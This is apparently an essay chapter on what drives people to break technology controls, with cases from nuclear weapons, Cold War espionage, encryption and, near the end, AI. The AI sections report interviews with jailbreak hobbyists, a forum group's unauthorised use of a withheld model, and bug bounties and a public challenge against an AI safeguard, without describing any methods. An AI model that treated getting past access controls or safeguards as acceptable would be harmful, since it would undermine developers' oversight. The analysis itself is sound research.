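When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, more than 4,000 nuclear weapons were in Ukraine. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine would have had to spend time and money, and take considerable risks, to turn the weapons into its own deterrent. Ukraine had declared in July 1990, before independence, that it would not possess nuclear weapons. Sagan explains this as a way for Ukraine to set itself apart from Moscow. But public support for keeping the weapons rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993.

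Ukraine nonetheless joined the treaty in late 1994, and the last warheads left in June 1996. Sagan argues that the treaty changed how keeping the weapons would look, because in the 1960s it would have put Ukraine in the company of France and China, but by the 1990s in that of Iraq and North Korea. The treaty also made it easier for Western governments to jointly threaten economic penalties, and it let Ukrainians see American money for dismantling the warheads as help in keeping a promise rather than as payment for their weapons. Farago puts more weight on security. Kyiv insisted on written assurances, and many Ukrainians did not then see Russia as an enemy to deter. The polls are hard to reconcile with this view, because a public that did not fear Russia had little reason to become more supportive of nuclear weapons.

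Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum on 5 December 1994, and France and China made separate statements. The signatories promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. They did not promise to defend Ukraine, and American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" to avoid making that promise, although the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that normally means guarantees.

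Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. We can't know whether nuclear weapons would have prevented this, or whether Ukraine could have kept them in the 1990s without being attacked or ruined economically. A true security guarantee might have worked better, but no state offered one. Other governments could still see that Ukraine had given up nuclear weapons in return for a promise, and that Russia, one of the states that made the promise, had broken it.

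South Korea has a true security guarantee from the United States, but many South Koreans doubt it. In a poll by the Asan Institute in November 2022, 53 per cent thought the United States would respond to a North Korean nuclear attack with nuclear weapons if North Korea could not strike American territory. When asked to assume that it could, 54 per cent thought the United States would not. In a broadcaster's poll the following April, more than 56 per cent favoured a South Korean bomb. North Korea's missiles are the main reason for the doubt, but an analyst at the Asan Institute has also complained that NATO prepared only a conventional response to Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine. The United States responded in April 2023 by giving South Korea a part in its nuclear planning, and in July an American nuclear-armed submarine visited Busan, the first such visit in more than forty years.

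## 1949 to 2004: Economic gain from stealing, buying and selling controlled technology

Few governments wanted nuclear weapons, but almost all wanted better computers, machine tools and electronics. During the Cold War the United States and its allies barred exports of many of these goods to communist countries. The Soviet Union and East Germany used spies to obtain what they could not import, and some Western firms sold them the restricted goods anyway. Money was a strong motive for both buyers and sellers, though often mixed with fear and pride.

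### CoCom

In November 1949 the United States and six West European governments agreed to set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris. Japan and most of the other NATO members soon joined. The committee kept lists of arms, nuclear equipment and "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. A firm needed a licence from its own government to sell a listed item to a communist country, and for the most sensitive items the government needed every other member's consent.

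CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. Each member wrote and enforced its own export controls. Members' interests differed because the United States sold little to the Soviet bloc, while West European firms had valuable customers there. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British, French and West German governments backed the companies, and Reagan gave up the attempt after five months.

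CoCom's controls gave Soviet spies more work, but they did not start the spying. Soviet agents had stolen the design of the atomic bomb before CoCom existed. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### How the Soviet Union ordered foreign technology

In September 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense published *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, which described a Soviet system for acquiring foreign technology to order. Design bureaus in twelve industries told the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), made up of the ministers in charge of weapons production, which Western documents and equipment they wanted. The VPK drew up lists, with a priority and a spending limit for each item, and passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. One request allowed more than 50,000 roubles, about $140,000, for documents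 on the control system of the American space shuttle.

Officials compared every major Soviet weapons project with the best Western equivalent before approving it, so designers requested Western technology to learn what they were competing against. They also requested it to save effort. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* found that naval requests covered both technology the Soviets lacked and equipment they could have made themselves.

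By the early 1980s the VPK was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year, about a third of which were filled. Between 1976 and 1980 it recorded more than 3,500 requests as completely satisfied and credited foreign technology with saving 1.4 billion roubles in research costs. But it also budgeted about half a billion roubles a year to buy the material, or 2.5 billion over the same five years. These figures do not show that the programme saved as much money as it spent, although much of the budget may have gone unspent and the savings estimate probably left out buildings and equipment.

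The main benefit to the Soviet Union of acquiring Western technology was probably time. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years of work on a radar, as well as research that would have cost $55 million in the United States. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, a 1983 intelligence estimate, adds that such savings freed Soviet resources for other uses. According to the Pentagon report, however, the basic time needed to get an advanced weapon into service stayed about the same.

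These numbers came from Soviet managers. According to the report, managers generally exaggerated savings to make themselves look important, but these particular estimates are conservative. Many of the documents behind the report reached the West through Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who gave thousands of pages to French intelligence in 1981 and 1982. The CIA seems to have written the report. The CIA's deputy director for intelligence hinted at this in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, where he told the recipient that the graphics and style might look familiar.

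The American side had its own reasons to publicise large figures. *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons*, a 1985 press article, quotes Richard Perle, the Pentagon's leading advocate of tighter export controls, as saying that the Soviet effort was vastly greater than anyone had believed. The Soviet records, by contrast, were secret reports to the leadership and were not meant to impress foreigners. They are good evidence of what Soviet industry wanted, though weaker evidence of its gains.

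The report cited the two-thirds of requests that went unfilled each year as strong evidence that export controls and counterintelligence were having an effect. That is plausible, but some requests were probably hard to fill for other reasons. The number of requests was growing by about 15 per cent a year, so the controls had not reduced Soviet industry's demand for Western technology.

### What East Germany gained

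East Germany's records allow a better test because they can be compared with what happened later in its factories. The Stasi, the country's secret police and intelligence service, catalogued the scientific and technical information that its informants sent from the West, and most of the catalogue survived the regime's fall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses it to estimate what the spying was worth to the economy between 1970 and 1989.

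Stasi evaluators had given each item keywords, such as "Metallurgy" or "IBM". Glitz and Meyersson (2017), the working-paper version of the study, explains how the economists assigned about half of the 2,000 most common keywords to one or more of 16 industries, which let them match 151,627 items to industries. They then compared total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, in each East German industry and its West German counterpart. They tested whether a larger flow of information over three years, relative to the industry's output, led to a narrower productivity gap over the next three. They adjusted for the initial gap and for patent applications, a rough measure of each country's own research.

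According to the published article, spying narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany. Without it, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) presents the same result as a gain of about 15 per cent, since 1/(1 − 0.133) is roughly 1.15. The working paper had put the effect at less than half that size, so there is stronger evidence that East Germany benefited than of how much.

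The Stasi may have aimed its spies at industries that were about to catch up anyway. To check, the economists looked only at variation linked to informants already in place in 1970, when nobody could have known which industries would do well in the 1980s. The estimated effect became slightly larger. They also looked at 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the stolen information. In the industries the Stasi had targeted, the gap with West Germany did not narrow significantly in any of these countries.

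The gains were largest where East Germany was already close to the West German level. The same amount of information was about six times as beneficial in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps as in the quarter with the second-largest gaps. In the quarter with the largest gaps, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Engineers who nearly know how to make something can use a stolen document that would be of little help to beginners.

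Most of the benefit came from a small number of items. Only 2.8 per cent of the material the Stasi graded received a "very valuable" rating, and this material had by far the strongest link with productivity. Soviet officials similarly judged that only 5 to 10 per cent of their fulfilled requests were among the most significant to military research.

The Stasi concentrated on computers and electronics, which accounted for about two-thirds of the classified items. West Germany's lead over East Germany in this sector still grew from 376 per cent in 1972 to 416 per cent in 1989, but the working paper estimates that it would have reached 562 per cent without espionage.

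Spying also seems to have displaced research at home. East German firms later applied for fewer patents in industries that received more stolen information. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information, a fairly large change, was associated with a fall in patenting of roughly half the average rate. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 16 industries, and patents are an imperfect measure of research in a planned economy. But the result is plausible, since a manager who expected a finished design from the Stasi had less reason to spend money developing one.

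Glitz and Meyersson consider the programme a success. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied many of the same records, judged it ultimately a failure, although Georgia Tech quotes her as saying that the economists had put numbers on what she had already found. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare East Germany with. It did better with the spying than it would have without it, but it might have done better still with more open research and trade. In a *Science* article reposted by OODA Loop, Meyersson himself calls espionage "a way to keep up", not a way to lead the world. Zatlin is more sceptical still, and argues in *Out of Sight*, from the case of one of East Germany's most capable spies, that the Stasi wasted much time and money and mattered less to the economy than its reputation suggests.

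In November 1986 the head of the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples to help develop a one-megabit memory chip, and the Stasi delivered material on the chip in 1988. East Germany presented a working chip of its own in September 1988 but never made it in large numbers. A year later Gerhard Schürer, the head of economic planning, told the party leadership that the country's microelectronics cost several times as much to produce as foreign equivalents and needed a subsidy of more than 3 billion marks a year. East Germany had a financial reason to stop, but by then national pride had become part of the case for the chip.

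### The economics of copying

A developer pays for the approaches that fail as well as the one that works. A copier can skip most of the failures, which is why ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) describes espionage as a cheaper but riskier option for countries that struggled to afford research. But engineers also learn from the failures why the final design looks as it does. This understanding is part of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. For example, a drawing may specify a furnace temperature but omit that it has to be slightly higher on damp days.

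A firm that copies a technology also starts selling later than one that buys a licence. In an invented example, a manufacturer wants to make a new component that will earn 40 a year until something better replaces it in five years. It can do its own research, buy a licence or copy a foreign design. With a licence, the owner's engineers train its staff, and sales begin a year late. If it copies the design, it has to work out the missing steps alone, and sales begin two years late.

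| | Own research | Licence | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Years of sales | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Expected sales | 100 | 160 | 96 |
| Expected punishment | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Result | 0 | +80 | +40 |
| Result if a replacement arrives after three years | −40 | 0 | −24 |

The manufacturer will choose the licence if it can get one. If an export control rules that out, copying becomes the best option, so the control creates a demand for theft. In the last row, the field moves faster, so the copier has only one year of sales before the product is out of date and would do better not to copy. A government may still order the work for security or pride.

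The example also leaves out the later value of research. Suppose that doing its own research raises the manufacturer's chance of success with the next component from 0.5 to 0.7. That adds 0.2 × 200, or 40, to the value of research, which makes it as good as copying. But the manufacturer gets this benefit only with the next component, and a manager who has to meet this year's plan has little reason to wait for it.

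The Pentagon report found that most Soviet integrated circuits could be traced to a Western original. When the Soviets copied one of Intel's processors, they kept the American part number. The report attributed Soviet weakness in electronics much more to difficulty with mass production than to poor basic science. It also predicted that as chips grew more complex, copying each one would take longer and the gap with the West would widen. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) says that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends.

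Glitz and Meyersson call East German espionage largely a response to Western embargoes, but the embargoes do not fully explain its economic returns. The study found no sign that stolen information was most useful in the industries that imported least compared with West Germany, as it should have been if it simply replaced forbidden imports. One possible reason is that stolen know-how is worth more to a factory that can also buy the foreign machines it refers to.

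The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* notes that East Germany had a planned economy, faced unusually broad embargoes and relied on human informants, which limits how far the result applies today. But it argues that stolen information is likely to raise productivity in a similar way in states with strong central governments.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1987 the public learned that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company majority-owned by Toshiba, had sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines in violation of CoCom's rules. Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, had supplied the computer controls. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard in the early 1980s and could shape ships' propellers very precisely, which helps make a submarine quieter. The main contract was worth about $17 million.

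American officials blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines harder to find, and estimates of the US Navy's cost of recovering its lead ran into billions of dollars. The harm from the sale is hard to isolate because quieter Soviet submarines had begun to appear before the machines arrived. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who sold secrets to the KGB from the late 1960s until 1985, had also helped the Soviets realise how easily the US Navy could follow their submarines.

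In 1988 a Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen (about $16,000), roughly a thousandth of the contract's value, and gave two of its managers suspended prison sentences. Japan's trade ministry also banned the company from exporting to communist countries for a year. The political consequences were far heavier. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and members of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years and prohibited most US government agencies from buying from Toshiba itself.

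Suppose the profit on the contract was 20 per cent, or $3.4 million. A $16,000 fine would not deter anyone from making that sale, even if detection were certain. If the managers had expected the Toshiba group to lose $100 million, a 3.4 per cent chance of discovery would have been enough to cancel the profit. But in 1981 they had no reason to expect American sanctions on that scale. Most of the loss also fell on the parent company, which had not negotiated the sale, while the managers' own division got the order.

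Competition gave sellers another motive. Norwegian police concluded after an inquiry that firms in several other CoCom countries had also sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools. If a company thinks a rival will take an order, it expects that refusing would lose it the profit and the buyer would still get the technology. CoCom was meant to solve this problem by binding all the suppliers, but each supplier still gained by breaking the rules while the others obeyed them.

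The affair led Japan and Norway to tighten their laws, but American complaints continued. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* reported the following year that the Pentagon was warning that Western technology, some of it bought legally, had helped the Soviets advance in computers, electronics and submarines.

### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear career grew out of Pakistan's fear of India and later became a business. India defeated Pakistan in 1971 and helped East Pakistan become independent as Bangladesh. In January 1972 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's new leader, told a meeting of scientists that he wanted a bomb. India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 made the need seem much more urgent. That September Khan, a metallurgist working in the Netherlands for a supplier to a European uranium-enrichment company, wrote to Bhutto to offer his help.

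Khan had a good job in Europe, and Pakistan could not match the pay, so money is a poor explanation for his offer. He was born in Bhopal, in what is now India, and had moved to Pakistan as a teenager after the violence of partition. In 1979 he wrote an angry letter to the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, asking what gave the Americans and the British the right to stockpile nuclear weapons and forbid them to others. He also wanted credit. In 1981 Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, renamed the enrichment laboratory after him. Khan encouraged people to think of him as the father of the bomb, which annoyed the rival agency that did much of the work on the weapon itself.

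Khan's sales abroad are harder to explain by fear or patriotism. His associates offered centrifuge technology to Iran in 1987. The network dealt with North Korea and Libya in the 1990s, and it was still supplying Libya in 2003, five years after Pakistan tested its bombs. By some estimates, Libya paid about $100 million. The network included engineers and businessmen from Europe, the Gulf, South Africa and Malaysia, most of whom had no stake in Pakistan's security and appear to have worked for profit.

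The sellers had unusually low costs because Pakistan's taxpayers had already paid for years of development. Once Pakistan's engineers moved on to a better centrifuge, the older design and surplus parts were worth little to Pakistan but a great deal to a buyer who had neither. In the earlier formula, C was only the cost of the sale, while M was still large.

In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, and that December Libya gave up its weapons programme. Khan appeared on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004 and took full responsibility. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day and never let foreign investigators question him. Pakistani officials told reporters that Khan had become rich. According to reports of his interrogation, he had wanted to help other Muslim countries and draw Western attention away from Pakistan. He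 later withdrew his confession and said he had taken the blame for others.

Solidarity among Muslims cannot explain the sales to North Korea. Pakistan wanted North Korean missiles, but Musharraf's government always denied trading centrifuge technology for them. If Pakistan did make such a trade, that part of the network served the state's security. Apart from money, Libya had much less to offer Pakistan by the late 1990s, so the sales to Libya are the strongest case for profit as the motive. No court ever tested the evidence against Khan, and his own share of the money is still uncertain.

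### What spies are paid

Money was the motive for most of the best-known American espionage of the 1980s, as it was for Khan's sales to Libya. It was also the most common main motive in Herbig's 2017 count. Walker began spying when a bar he owned was losing money. He eventually received more than $1 million, but few other spies earned close to that much.

In an earlier study, published in 2008, Herbig found that 80 per cent of Americans who had begun spying since 1990 received no payment. Some went unpaid because they were caught before a foreign government could pay them, or because they offered secrets to an FBI agent posing as a buyer. In her later count, money was still the most common main motive for this group, by a narrow margin.

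Herbig counted export control violators together with traditional spies, but they are paid differently. An engineer who passes secrets to an intelligence service usually has one customer, who sets the price. An exporter of controlled goods can charge a commercial price and may regard the offence as a paperwork violation. Toshiba Machine's managers could sell to the Soviet Union without admiring it or resenting their own country.

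## 1976 to 2026: Curiosity and principle, from encryption to a withheld AI model

The managers who sold machine tools to the Soviet Union broke export controls for money. In the same decades, some Americans began to defy US controls on strong encryption with no buyer lined up. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Academics challenged the controls first, and political activists followed in the 1990s. Software firms also wanted the controls lifted because they were losing sales.

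### The encryption dispute

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, knew far more about encryption than any university and published almost nothing. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over a line that others were tapping. They didn't know that GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had found much the same ideas a few years earlier. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, but secrecy could not stop outsiders from taking an interest in the same problem.

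In July 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned the engineers' institute publishing such papers that it might be breaking the export law. Two of Hellman's students were due to present their work at a conference that October. Hellman presented it for them because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor would be easier to defend, but the government did not prosecute anyone.

Curiosity best explains how this research began. In the early 1970s Diffie travelled around the United States looking for anyone who would talk about cryptography, and colleagues told Hellman it was foolish to compete with the NSA. But Diffie also cared about privacy, and Hellman has admitted his own ambition. When NSA officials asked him not to criticise the government's new encryption standard publicly, he tried to work out what was right, then thought that he would never again have so much influence.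 Years later, after watching a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists explained why they had carried on after Germany's defeat, he concluded that he too had decided what he wanted to do and found the reasons afterwards.

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, is a clearer case of principle. He had campaigned against nuclear weapons, and in 1991 he became alarmed by a US Senate bill that called on communications companies to ensure the government could read their customers' messages. He finished a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people encrypt their email, and gave it away. Copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported what the law classed as a munition, and dropped the case in January 1996. Zimmermann had missed mortgage payments to finish the program and risked prison. He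 also had little left to discover, since academics had already published the methods. He started a company to sell PGP only after the investigation had ended.

Software firms argued that export controls lost them customers without keeping encryption from anyone. Until late 1996 they could usually export only products with weak 40-bit keys, so some made one version for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries in 1999, at least 167 of them strong. This supported the firms' argument, but it doesn't show how many people used the foreign products. The controls may still have given the NSA much of what it wanted, because few people encrypted anything unless their software did it for them.

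All three motives were present in a series of public code-breaking contests. In January 1997 RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption, offered $10,000 to whoever first decoded a message encrypted with DES, the government's standard. Volunteers pooled the idle time of tens of thousands of computers and found the key that June. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, won a later round in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. A DES key has 56 binary digits, which allows 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second and would have needed just over nine days to try them all. It could have tried every key of 40 binary digits in about 12 seconds.

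RSA wanted to sell stronger products, and the Foundation wanted to discredit officials who had been telling Congress that DES was hard to break. Money can't have attracted many of the volunteers, since the expected winnings per computer were well under a dollar. Some shared the Foundation's politics, and others enjoyed the race.

Commercial interest probably did the most to change the law. The researchers had created the technology and the activists had spread it, but neither could offer politicians jobs and export earnings, as industry could. By 1999, after years of industry lobbying, more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. A federal appeals panel had also sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who argued that publishing a program's text was free speech. In January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed firms to export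 mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review.

Most of the public had shown little interest in PGP, which was also hard to use. In an experiment published in 1999, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 volunteers 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with it, and only four succeeded.

### Curiosity in the laboratory

Psychologists have tried to isolate the kind of curiosity that leads people into trouble. In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan (2016) tested whether people will act to resolve uncertainty even when they expect to dislike the answer. They left students waiting with ten pens, supposedly from an earlier experiment, and told them they could click the pens to pass the time. Some students saw five pens with red stickers, which gave an electric shock, and five with green stickers, which did not. The others saw ten yellow pens and knew only that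 some had batteries. Each group had 27 students, according to Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*.

Students with the yellow pens clicked about five on average, and the others about three, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*. In a second study, with ten pens of each colour, students again preferred the uncertain ones. In a third, 48 on-screen buttons played the sound of either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. People pressed about 39 buttons when most were unlabelled and 28 when most were labelled, and those who pressed more felt worse afterwards. In an online study with hidden pictures of insects, people looked at fewer if they first had to predict how they would feel.

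These results are suggestive, but in the first study the students who knew what every pen did clicked about two red pens and only one green one, so they chose the painful pens knowingly. They may have been bored, or wanted to know what the shock felt like. Curiosity also led to few extra shocks. If half the yellow pens were live, five clicks brought two or three shocks, hardly more than the two that the informed students gave themselves. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, a later study, offered people several kinds of shock and found no clear preference for the unpredictable kind, although many participants said afterwards that they had been curious.

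Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016) quotes Hsee asking whether people also develop weapons of mass destruction partly to satisfy their curiosity. The experiments can't settle that question, because developing a weapon takes years and outside funding, while clicking a pen takes a second. They apply much better to a person at a keyboard. More importantly, nobody had forbidden the students to touch the pens, so the experiments show that open questions attract people, not that restrictions do.

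### Wanting what is forbidden

Psychologists use the term "reactance" for wanting something because it is forbidden. In Jack Brehm's 1966 theory, it is an unpleasant state that drives people to recover a freedom they have lost or might lose. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* explains that they must first have believed they had that freedom. The theory therefore predicts more resentment from people who lose something than from people who never had it.

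When Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned phosphate detergent in 1972, people there smuggled it in or hoarded it, according to *Counterfinality*. The researcher Michael Mazis then found that Miami residents rated phosphate detergents as more effective than did people in Tampa, where the detergents were still on sale. He attributed the difference to reactance, but Miami residents were by then washing with the alternatives and may simply have found them worse.

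A good reason for a restriction may not prevent reactance. Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015), in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, asked 57 students in Salzburg to imagine applying for a flat. In one version the landlord refused to rent to students and hung up, in another he apologised and explained that earlier student tenants had caused him trouble, and in a third the student got the flat. On a scale from 1 to 5, reported reactance averaged 3.84 after the unexplained refusal, 3.78 after the explained one and 2.19 with no refusal. The explanation delayed the rise in heart rate but did not make students less angry. The study was small, used an imagined refusal, and measured what people said they would like to do, not what they did.

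### When access changes little

If forbidding something reliably made people want it, demand should surge once the barrier is removed. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this in China, where the government blocks many foreign news sites. The economists recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities, according to a draft of the paper (Chen and Yang, 2018). They set aside 331 who already had a way past the censors and gave two-thirds of the rest free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months.

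Of the students given access to the uncensored internet without further encouragement, only 53 per cent activated it, despite six reminders. Over the same period, 86 per cent of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated theirs within a week. Among active users of the uncensored internet, fewer than 5 per cent regularly read foreign news. They spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, with Google and YouTube taking the largest shares.

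Other students received four months of encouragement as well as access. Newsletters describing the blocked news sites had no visible effect. The economists then paid $2.50 for each correct answer to quizzes based on the Chinese edition of The New York Times, and reading rose to 5.6 minutes a week. After the payments stopped, these students still read it for 4.4 minutes a week more than those with access alone. During the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, they read it for about nine minutes, compared with two for the others, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

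The lasting increase suggests that students had underestimated how much they would value the news. Fear is a less likely explanation for their earlier indifference, because the quizzes did not change the political risk. Many also used the service to view pornography, although they knew it logged their activity.

The experiment is less informative about the most curious people, because it excluded the 331 students, 18 per cent of the total, who had already gone to the trouble of getting access. Even among the remaining students, those who noticed when censors blocked The Economist in April 2016 spent significantly more time reading it.

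Habit can have a similar effect even when people have no interest in what is forbidden. The Open Technology Fund reports that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, about half of its mainland users stopped using it and the other half found a way around the block. Those who got around it could now easily reach sites that had been off limits for years, and began to use them. A crisis can also create demand without a new restriction. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) shows that this happened when people went looking for news of the epidemic.

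Restriction seems to create desire mainly when people lose something they already use, notice the loss, and have no equally good substitute. People who have never had it mostly do without it until some event gives them a reason to try it. By this reasoning, a developer that never releases an AI model should cause less resentment than a government that cuts off existing users, as the United States did in the June 2026 directive that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. But announcing a model and withholding it still leaves curious people with an open question.

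### People who test the limits of AI models

Many people spend their free time trying to make language models do what their developers have tried to prevent. Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed more than two dozen of them for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). Curiosity and fun largely drove them, along with some worry about the harm the models might do. Some also did it for work. The study defines the activity as non-malicious, and people with criminal aims are unlikely to volunteer for an interview, so the findings do not represent everyone who attacks a model.

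Curiosity also motivates the people who build AI. In 2015 The New Yorker reported a conversation in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, predicted that governments would use AI to terrorise people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The remark echoed Oppenheimer's phrase "technically sweet", but it is better evidence of motive than Oppenheimer's because Hinton was still doing the work and no tribunal was judging him. However, he worked for Google at the time, and nobody was restricting his research.

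### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. It let some forty organisations use the model for cyber defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Two weeks later Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its systems.

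Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. The reporters also received screenshots and a live demonstration, according to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026). This is good evidence that the group had the model, but the evidence for its motive is much weaker. Futurism reports the source's claim that the group wanted to play around with new models, not cause havoc. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* adds that the group had been building simple websites.

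The simple websites are only weak evidence that the group was harmless. ETV Bharat also reports that the group avoided security work to reduce the risk of detection, and someone with worse intentions would have had the same reason to be careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that curiosity and malice were equally likely beforehand, and that a curious group would stick to simple websites 90 per cent of the time and a malicious one in hiding 80 per cent. Learning about the websites would then raise the chance of curiosity only from 50 to 53 per cent. A full record of what the group typed would help more, but it would not show what its members meant to do later.

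The claim has some support, because the forum's members made a hobby of looking for information about unreleased models. They were therefore interested before Anthropic withheld Mythos, and they used it on the first day, which left little time for resentment to build. Anthropic's warnings may still have made the model more attractive. Hobbyists also compete to be first, so pride is as plausible a motive as curiosity, and an outside observer could not tell the two apart.

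Most of the Beijing students ignored a free offer, and that kind of indifference can be enough for a censor to succeed. A developer withholding a dangerous model has to worry about the few people who will go to such lengths to get in. If only one enthusiast in 100,000 would both try and succeed, and 300,000 hear of the model, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

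### Lawful outlets for curiosity

Software companies have long tried to enlist such people by paying them to report security flaws. Netscape started one of the first of these bug bounty programmes in 1995. In 2013 Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner found that over three years Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in its Chrome browser, and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. The reports accounted for roughly a quarter of the flaws each organisation fixed and announced, and cost no more than hiring full-time specialists. In 2016 the US Defense Department invited outsiders to test some of its public websites. More than 1,400 people signed up, and they found 138 genuine flaws, for which the department paid about $75,000.

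AI developers have copied the idea. In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get past an experimental safeguard. Of the 339 people who took part, four completed every stage, and the company paid out $55,000. Such programmes find flaws, but these results do not show whether they divert anyone from illegal attempts, since the participants might never have broken the law.

Payment may also matter less to curious people than safety from prosecution. In a US government survey of security researchers in 2016, only 15 per cent said they expected a reward for reporting a flaw, while 60 per cent said the threat of legal action might keep them from dealing with the maker. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages are rough. The Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue people who test their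 models or close their accounts. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise researchers protection from both lawsuits and account closures. There is little good evidence of how either kind of protection changes behaviour.

The earlier formula shows why protection could matter more than a larger reward. Suppose someone has already found a way into a system, values further use at 5, and would lose 40 if punished. Keeping quiet carries a 5 per cent chance of punishment, so it is worth 5 − 2 = 3. Reporting the flaw ends that use and reveals who found it, which raises the chance of punishment to 30 per cent and the expected loss to 12. The reward would have to exceed 15 to make reporting worthwhile, but only 3 with full legal protection.

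Neither measure would have suited the Mythos group very well, because a bounty pays people to give up their access, and the group was using the model to build websites, which is not security research. They also would not satisfy someone like Zimmermann, who objected to the restriction itself.

Vetted access comes closer to what a curious person wants, because it lets them use the model. Nobody seems to have measured its effect on unauthorised attempts, and developers tend to choose institutions rather than hobbyists. Project Glasswing did not even include CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, according to Tech Brew. Vetted users may also lose access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco could still use the preview after the June directive, while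 ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, could not. An amateur without an employer to vouch for them would probably do better to wait, since Anthropic said in April that it hoped to eventually release models of this class to everyone.

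## 2016 to 2026: Chip controls, China's drive for self-reliance and calls for an American AI project

China spent the decade from 2016 trying to stop relying on American chips. A government that relies on a rival for a technology it considers vital is less likely to wait for access than an amateur who can expect an AI model's general release. From October 2022 the United States refused to sell China the best chips and tried to keep it from making its own. Meanwhile, some Americans called for a national AI programme like the Manhattan Project because they believed China was racing to overtake the United States.

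### AlphaGo as a "Sputnik moment"

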